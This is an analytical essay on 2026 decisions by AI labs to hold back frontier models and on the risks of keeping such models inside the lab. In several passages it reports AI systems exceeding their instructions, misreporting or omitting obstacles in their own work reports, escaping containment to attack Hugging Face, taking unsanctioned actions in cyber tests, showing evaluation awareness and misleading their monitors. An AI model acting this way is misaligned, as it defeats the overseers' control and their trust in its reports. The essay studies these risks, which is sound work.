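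GPT-6 Astra also had behaviour problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that others depend on. Mint notes that the attacks were simulated. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore kept a worse-behaved agent from users but did little to limit the hacking ability available to them.

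This case comes closer to decoupling than Fable 5 because the two Astras were different models, and a user who got around every filter on GPT-6 Astra would still not have reached GPT-6.1. The weak point is the gap in ability, which nobody appears to have quantified, though Rai describes the withheld model as designed for more complex tasks with less human help. As a rough guide, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. If GPT-6.1's lead was no bigger, users gave up fairly little while they waited.

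OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, an everyday model, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. If Astra supplied examples or grades for Sol's training, it may still have influenced the responses users got from Sol.

#### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI said in November that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's standards.

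The reviews differ because OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It restricts what the model can do inside its sandbox, isolates the work from the underlying computer and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI stopped allowing live internet access during frontier training after the Hugging Face incident in July, when its models escaped containment. To test these barriers, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

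OpenAI has to remove many of those barriers before a model can do practical work for its staff. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on controls in the surrounding system and on real-time monitoring for problems such as leaked data.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. A model can therefore pass one review and fail the next. This fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped as a product but kept as a line of research, according to Xataka. Jain drew the same distinction, telling CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but has "an extremely high bar" for shipping them, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps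 new AI model release over safety standards*.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The November account says only that the advisory group "may" review a decision and that the board committee "may" oversee it, so it is unclear whether they always do. Everyone who can reject a decision belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation whose board oversees it.

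OpenAI now uses safety cases as evidence, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The test is the vaguest part of the Astra decision, because Jain named the two qualities that fell short but didn't give a score that would have been good enough. An outsider therefore can't tell how close "didn't quite" was.

#### How the hold ended

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company set up stronger safeguards in the meantime.

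GPT-6.2 had a mixed record on the two problems that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, one of which was a failure to report honestly on its work. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". On this measure, GPT-6.2 was less candid than GPT-6 Astra, the model the public already had, though it may still have been a great improvement on GPT-6.1, which the quoted comparison doesn't cover.

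GPT-6.2 Astra could also do more harm if misused. OpenAI placed it in the critical tier for cybersecurity and the high tier for biology and chemistry, and it was the first model the company had released to reach the high tier for AI self-improvement. It passed because OpenAI's standard concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

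GPT-6.1 Astra is the year's best evidence that a release review can stop a launch. OpenAI cancelled a flagship model on the eve of its conference, during a close race with Anthropic. Cost can't easily explain the cancellation, though it could explain Bard's lighter model. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so cancelling may have been the sensible product decision as well as the safe one.

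### Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google introduced a new model but released it at first only to selected security workers in its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence.

These defenders and Google's internal teams got a version without guardrails on cybersecurity work, Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports. Argon can find critical flaws, confirm they are real and patch them without human help. Google said that releasing such abilities safely required a phased approach, and that it was strengthening safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before a wider release. According to its launch post, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*,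 Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

Everyone else stayed on older models. The default in AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, was one of the company's Flash models, which are faster and cheaper to run. Argon outperformed 3.8 Flash Cyber in tests that have a model probe live websites for weaknesses without seeing their source code, but Wiz, which ran the tests, is using Argon in its own security programme. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, thezvi judged Argon "clearly much stronger" than the ordinary 3.8 Flash in essentially every way.

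The hold ended on 13 October, after 13 days. Google released Argon that day to developers with paid access and to subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. The original announcement had mentioned Ultra subscribers but not the cheaper Pro plan.

Google published far more about this decision than it had about Bard's upgrade. It issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The card said that Argon's results in red-teaming (attempts by testers to get harmful behaviour out of the model) had "satisfied required launch thresholds". Those thresholds are hard to interpret, though. thezvi found many of the report's scores impossible to make sense of, and noted that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's danger levels.

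When Google announced Argon, most of the evidence about it came from Google's own tests, and Xataka objected that outsiders can't audit a model they can't use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, partly addresses this objection with sections on independent external safety testing. But even when outsiders run a test, good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. thezvi reports that Argon showed much more of this ability, called evaluation awareness, than earlier Gemini models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

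Argon was separate from the public chatbot for 13 days, which was close to decoupling if Google had cut the links it controlled. Two weeks is a short time to improve safeguards, but early testers had been giving feedback, and Google may have done most of the work before the announcement. Google could also have already settled on a mid-October launch and described the wait as a precaution.

After 13 October, access to Argon depended on payment rather than safety. Paying users could choose Argon, and those without access were offered Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* lists the Pro plan at $20 a month in the United States, a price that would not keep out many attackers. Free users of Google's chatbot were still on a lighter model in late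 October, as they had been in September, but no longer because of a release review.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reports that the company wanted to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with development. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and began building computer systems to better protect its model weights from theft. It added a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei said that no safety or security problem had prompted the six-week training delay.

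Anthropic kept Fable 5.2, its best released model, on sale to the public while it held back what came next. Its announcement covers both any model it has already trained and is keeping inside the company and any model whose training won't start until January. Holding back a trained model fits the definition of decoupling. Postponing one that doesn't exist yet is closer to the pause that the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted.

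Anthropic intends to end its pause on general releases when its safeguards against misuse are better, but outsiders can't tell when that condition has been met without a measure of "better". The pause was still in force in early December.

Anthropic may have gone further than the other companies in letting outsiders see the evidence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He also wants legislation to require testing and auditing. An embedded evaluator could find out whether the company is holding back a model, how it scored and who decided to hold it back, none of which customers can see.

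Amodei described the delays as costly, and they came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company has good reason to show investors new products. That makes the pause more credible as a safety measure, although Anthropic also markets itself as the careful AI company and can expect some benefit from waiting publicly.

### How the cases compare

| Model held back | What the public used | Test for release | Who decided | Outcome |
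|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Weaker Claude models | None reported | Anthropic | Still restricted in the autumn; a model of the same class went public in June |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, suspended in June | Opus 4.8 and older models | None reported | US government | Access returned after almost three weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, late June | Earlier GPT models | Government vetting under an unfinished framework | US government, with OpenAI's agreement | Public release in the first half of July |
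| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | Staying within scope and reporting work accurately | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Gemini Flash models and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's "launch thresholds" | Google | Released to paying users on 13 October |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, announced 30 November | Fable 5.2 | Better safeguards against misuse | Anthropic | Still on hold in early December |

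GPT-6.1 Astra and Argon fit the definition best. In each case, the company had a stronger model, released a different one to the public and named a condition the stronger model had to meet. Astra's review is more convincing because the model failed it, whereas Argon passed within two weeks and might have faced an easy test.

No case combined a published standard with an independent judge. The US government was independent of the companies, but in June it acted before it had finished its framework. In the autumn, OpenAI and Google could point to tests, but each company set its own pass mark and decided whether its model had reached it.

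## The argument that holding back a model gives others time to prepare

The main safety argument for holding back a model is that it gives people outside the company time to prepare for what the model can do. Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, makes this argument for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many developers would soon have models like it. It wanted the organisations behind important software to find and fix flaws in that software first.

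The argument has four premises:

1. Some serious harms require abilities that only the held-back model has.
2. The lighter model in the public chatbot lacks those abilities.
3. A hold delays wide access to them.
4. People use the delay to fix weaknesses, improve safeguards or learn from the lighter model's users.

Supporters can add that a company can release a held-back model at any time, but can rarely undo a release completely. Most of the public evidence on this argument concerns hacking, and Mythos Preview in particular.

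### Whether attackers need the stronger model

A cyberattack that uses a new software flaw takes two skills: finding the flaw and writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, assesses them separately. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

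*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by government testers at AISI, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

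Attackers can also do a lot of damage with weaker models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker attacked as many as 100 organisations using DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude. Holding back Mythos could not have prevented that. Supporters of a hold can reply that it is meant to prevent attacks that weaker models can't complete, and the AISI results suggest that such attacks exist. A company can therefore justify a hold by pointing to a specific ability, such as carrying out a long attack without human help, but not to hacking in general.

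The stronger model may also let less skilled people carry out attacks. One person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos finds more flaws from a weaker prompt, whereas existing models needed detailed instructions. If so, holding the model back matters most against attackers who lack the expertise to get good results from public models.

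### What the lighter model can already do

The lighter model may have more of the dangerous ability to find software flaws than people who make this argument assume. Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for business customers. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

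On CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to complete a whole attack scenario, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Opus 4.8 clearly had some of the ability, and an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more than once. If attempts were independent, two tries with Opus 4.8 would produce at least one success about 30% of the time, about the same as one try with Mythos Preview. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard scenarios, and a failed attack can alert the target.

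The reply is that the gap is wider on harder tasks. Repeated attempts help little when a model almost never succeeds, as with the other models on Cooling Tower. Easy tests also hide differences. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar partly because both scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. A company that relies on this premise therefore has to test both models on tasks hard enough to show the difference between them, and test again if it updates the lighter one, since training can narrow the gap.

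### How much time a hold can gain

A hold can't gain more time than it lasts. Nor can it gain much once another developer offers a comparable model, because attackers can use that one instead. The limit is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

**time gained ≤ min(length of the hold, time until another developer offers a comparable model)**

Both periods start on the day the company would otherwise have released its model. "Comparable" should mean comparable in the dangerous ability. Attackers must also be able to use the rival model, so an equally strong rival available only to vetted customers doesn't end the gain.

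Amodei gave estimates for the second number in November 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he thinks the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a US competitor releases a comparable model without good safeguards, even a year-long hold gains only a few months. If all the US companies hold back or have effective safeguards, the limit rises to six to 12 months. A hold can't gain more time than it lasts, so Google's 13-day hold on Gemini 4 Argon could gain at most 13 days.

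For Mythos Preview, both numbers are uncertain. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI found a clear difference between Mythos Preview, which it put about seven months ahead of the trend, and the ordinary GPT-5.5, which it put about three months ahead. These central estimates imply a lead of roughly four months, although the confidence intervals overlap. Epoch AI explained that some earlier comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April.

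The blog Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, reports that in October Amodei described the hold as lasting from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By his account the hold lasted about four months, but Glasswing's partners didn't get the model until April, so outside defenders had about two months with it before Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class.

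#### Rivals can shorten a hold, and a hold can slow rivals

Competition pressures a company to end a hold early. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down.

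But holding back a model can also delay rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers progress faster by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked, and buying training material after it gets cheaper. The article puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If US companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

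This is a good reply to the claim that a hold simply lets China catch up, but it assumes that US companies act together. If only one of them waits, followers can learn from the others' models. There is also little direct evidence for the estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. Any benefit from a hold shrinks if followers can train on the visible actions of coding agents that are already public, which ChinaTalk considers one of followers' best sources of training data.

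### What a four-month lead means for ability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses that length as the time the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a held-back model is four months ahead of the lighter one on this trend, the ratio of their time horizons is

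2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2.

If a lighter model completes half of eight-hour tasks, the held-back model would then complete half of tasks that take about 17 hours. With a lead of six to 12 months, as in Amodei's comparison with Chinese models, the held-back model's tasks would be about 3 to 10 times as long as the lighter model's.

These figures are illustrative and assume the trend holds. The ratio is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023, which would reduce the ratio from 2.2 to 1.9. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, because some attacks consist of short steps and others need access that no model has.

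Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much the models differ in everyday work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests. That analysis requires 80% success rather than 50% and uses messier tasks. Attackers face messy conditions too, so a benchmark lead may overstate what they would gain from the stronger model.

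### Why delaying training gains so little

Holding back a release delays access to an ability that already exists, while delaying training postpones the ability itself. Anthropic's November announcement included both a pause on general releases and a six-week training delay.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the delay barely changes when anyone builds a dangerous model. Other developers keep training, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

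A company that keeps a finished model from the public can give others weeks or months to prepare if nobody else offers a similar one. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't apply to the pause on releases.

### What defenders did with the time

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that delay is not enough by itself, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on whether anyone used the time well. Its results were much better for organisations fixing their own code than for open-source projects, where volunteers often do the work.

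By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. But Anthropic chose these examples and gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed.

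Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, according to Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026).

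The security expert Bruce Schneier found these results odd. On 8 June, he complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but few appeared in its public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes there in early September. By 2 November there were 217, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since the earlier count, according to VulnCheck's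 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported during the hold were therefore probably still open when it released Fable 5, leaving Fable's filters as the main barrier to using the model to exploit them.

#### How bad the open-source record is

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, which is very low. They had made 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger listed another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. The fixes amount to about 0.6% of all 37,966 findings in November, but that comparison is too harsh because it includes flaws that nobody had told maintainers about.

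The ledger also misses some successes. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger doesn't cover everything that partners fixed in their own products either. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one Firefox version exceed the ledger's total.

The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them.

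Early results varied. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. But of the first 34 reports that curl's lead maintainer assessed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described only minor ones. This may be partly because curl has a long history of audits and so probably has fewer serious flaws left to find.

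A longer hold would give maintainers more time but no more staff. If Anthropic reports findings faster than maintainers can deal with them, the backlog will grow however long the hold lasts. Money and engineers for the projects with the most serious flaws would probably help more than delaying the release another few weeks.

#### Patches can help attackers too

Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a released patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. They can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. The analyst firm Gartner said the time between a patch and an exploit had collapsed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

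This objection partly supports a hold. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at turning patches into working exploits, so keeping the model from the public while users install updates should protect some of those users. But the objection also means that the useful deadline for a hold is when users have installed the patch, which can be long after the developer publishes it.

So far, VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. Garrity, who wrote the analysis, takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that holding back the model worked, or that attackers had easier targets, and the number doesn't show which explanation is right.

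### Better safeguards and lessons from users

Anthropic also used the hold to build safeguards. In May it said that no company had adequate safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview, and 18 days later it released Fable 5 with new classifiers and a fallback to a weaker model. It had probably been working on these for some time, but the short gap makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards had become good enough or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the remaining risk.

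Users of the lighter model can help a company prepare by revealing common mistakes, popular requests and ways around its filters. Google gave feedback as one reason for starting Bard on a smaller model. But users can't show how they would misuse an ability the lighter model doesn't have. They also can't show how the stronger model's filters will work in ordinary use. Fable 5's filters, for example, diverted a question about protein to Opus. A limited trial of the stronger model can fill some of that gap, although a small group of vetted testers won't behave like the public.

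### A hold is easier to undo than a release

A company can still release a model it has held back if it later finds that the model is safe, but if it releases a dangerous model, it may discover the danger too late to prevent the damage. This gives a company a reason to wait when it is unsure whether a model is safe and expects to learn more soon.

A release is hardest to undo when the model's weights can be downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it can't take back the exploits that users have written or the answers that competitors have saved for training.

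Waiting can cause permanent harm as well. Attackers may exploit a flaw in a hospital's software that the supplier would have found with access to the stronger model, and releasing the model a month later won't undo the attack. Giving defenders early access reduces this risk, so a hold combined with a programme like Glasswing is easier to justify than one that keeps the model entirely inside the company. The case for continuing the hold weakens once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, because the hold then does little to delay them but still leaves defenders without access at risk.

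## Why keeping a model inside the lab does not make it safe

Holding back a model limits what the public can do with it, but not what the model does on the company's own machines, what employees do with it, or what a thief could do with a copy of its weights. One can accept that holding back Mythos Preview gave software developers useful time and still object that a company can cut every link between its chatbot and a held-back model without reducing these other dangers.

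Four risks remain while a model is inside the company:

- The model may cause harm itself, during testing or while working for staff.
- Someone may steal its weights.
- An employee or contractor may misuse it.
- The company may use it to build stronger successors before anyone understands the first model well.

### How internal use differs from public use

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of the problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. They argued that developers would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could. They thought companies might plausibly be using unreleased systems with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

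*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how models used inside a lab often have fewer restrictions than public ones. Companies train public chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they also filter the chatbots' answers and restrict what users can do. The companies' own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful for research. Staff can also give a model permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run.

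A company has a sensible reason to relax the filters for employees, since it knows who they are and can dismiss them. But that accountability only protects against misuse by employees. If the model does something nobody asked for, the extra permissions make the damage worse.

### Harm by the model itself

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity testing, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The OpenAI models included an unreleased one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, another OpenAI system gained internet access during training that was supposed to be offline, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

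No chatbot user took part in either incident, so cutting the chatbot's links to these models would not have prevented them. The July models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay in the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A strict review of the next big release might not have helped either. OpenAI says Astra, whose release it slowed in August because of the model's hacking ability, was not involved in the attack.

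PBS reports that Anthropic and OpenAI announced breakouts about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Government testers have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

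California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, puts the number of incidents much higher. The state sued OpenAI in November, and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That figure is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents did damage.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed whether the model might copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, although the model sometimes took concerning actions.

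In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment of a newer internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. A "low" rating is therefore less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

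Keeping a model inside the lab gives it fewer chances to do harm but leaves its most sensitive access in place. A supporter of decoupling can argue that a public release would be worse, because the model would then act in millions of sessions on other people's systems. By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did spare its customers an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. There are fewer sessions inside the company, but one of them may involve the company's source code or the training of its next model.

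### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and the company can't withdraw it. A foreign developer with enough computers to run a stolen model could immediately catch up with the leading American companies.

Keeping a model inside the lab makes it a little harder to steal or copy. If the company keeps the model's weights off the servers that answer the public, there are fewer copies to steal and fewer systems that give access to them. Competitors also can't collect the model's answers through the chatbot to train their own. But a model that nobody can buy is a more tempting target, and a company's research machines aren't necessarily better guarded than its public ones.

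OpenAI (2025) said it had invested significantly in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Later disclosures suggest that the industry still had much to fix. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November 2026. Amodei said the scale was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Many of the issues may have been minor, but a few serious ones could be enough for someone to steal a model's weights.

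Anthropic now reserves tightly restricted machines for its most sensitive models. This defends against theft more directly than keeping a model out of a chatbot, and a company could do it while still selling access to the model.

### Misuse by employees and contractors

Fewer people can misuse an internal model than a public one, and the company can identify them, but they may be able to do more with it. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could change an internal system's instructions and direct it towards harmful goals, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

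Safeguards can miss people who work for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For 11 months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. The number of chats shows how much opportunity there was for misuse, but not whether any occurred. Anthropic was already running the filters for the public, but it took almost a year to apply them to these chats.

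Stix and colleagues also worry about a company's leaders. In one of their two main scenarios, a company privately uses highly capable systems to gain economic and political power, unnoticed, until it can disrupt democratic institutions. They present this as a hypothetical illustration. It shows that access rules may restrain an engineer but not the executives who can rewrite them.

### Building successors

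The other scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* concerns AI research. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company gains a lot by automating their work. The first company to do this can use the gains to get further ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its best model to itself. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service.

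They were most concerned about a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If staff unknowingly used such a model for AI research, it could gain access to more resources and influence how they trained and tested the next model.

The forecast about internal-only models has held up well. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model it called "Model 2". Axios reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

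A company that never intends to release a model has no reason to put it through a release review, however much work the model does inside the company. Holding a model back until a release review therefore can't protect anyone from a model like Model 2. The company needs a separate check before internal deployment, like the one OpenAI now requires.

Kwon and Casper argue that the public should be concerned about internal use even if every released model is safe, because internal use is "upstream" of public use. A company that uses its strongest models to speed up research or improve training methods affects which models the public gets next and how soon. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster,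 though it did not think AI had doubled its speed.

These figures support the claim that internal models shape public ones, but they don't show how much a held-back model adds. If Anthropic's engineers could use only the best public Claude, they would keep much of the speed-up. The argument is strongest when the internal model can do research that the public one can't, but Anthropic described Model 2 as a modest step.

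### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the safety of unreleased models. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah. The employees were debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies, and whether the companies should keep training new ones.

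Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had two main technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, can teach a capable model to get the reward without doing the task properly. The second was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some internal systems gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or at times impossible to keep under control.

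Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might delay or withhold a release despite the cost, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic's reply is correct about the risks described here, but it is also convenient for a company that earns its money from releases, since it weakens the case for keeping models internal permanently. Releasing the model wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the company would normally keep using it internally too.

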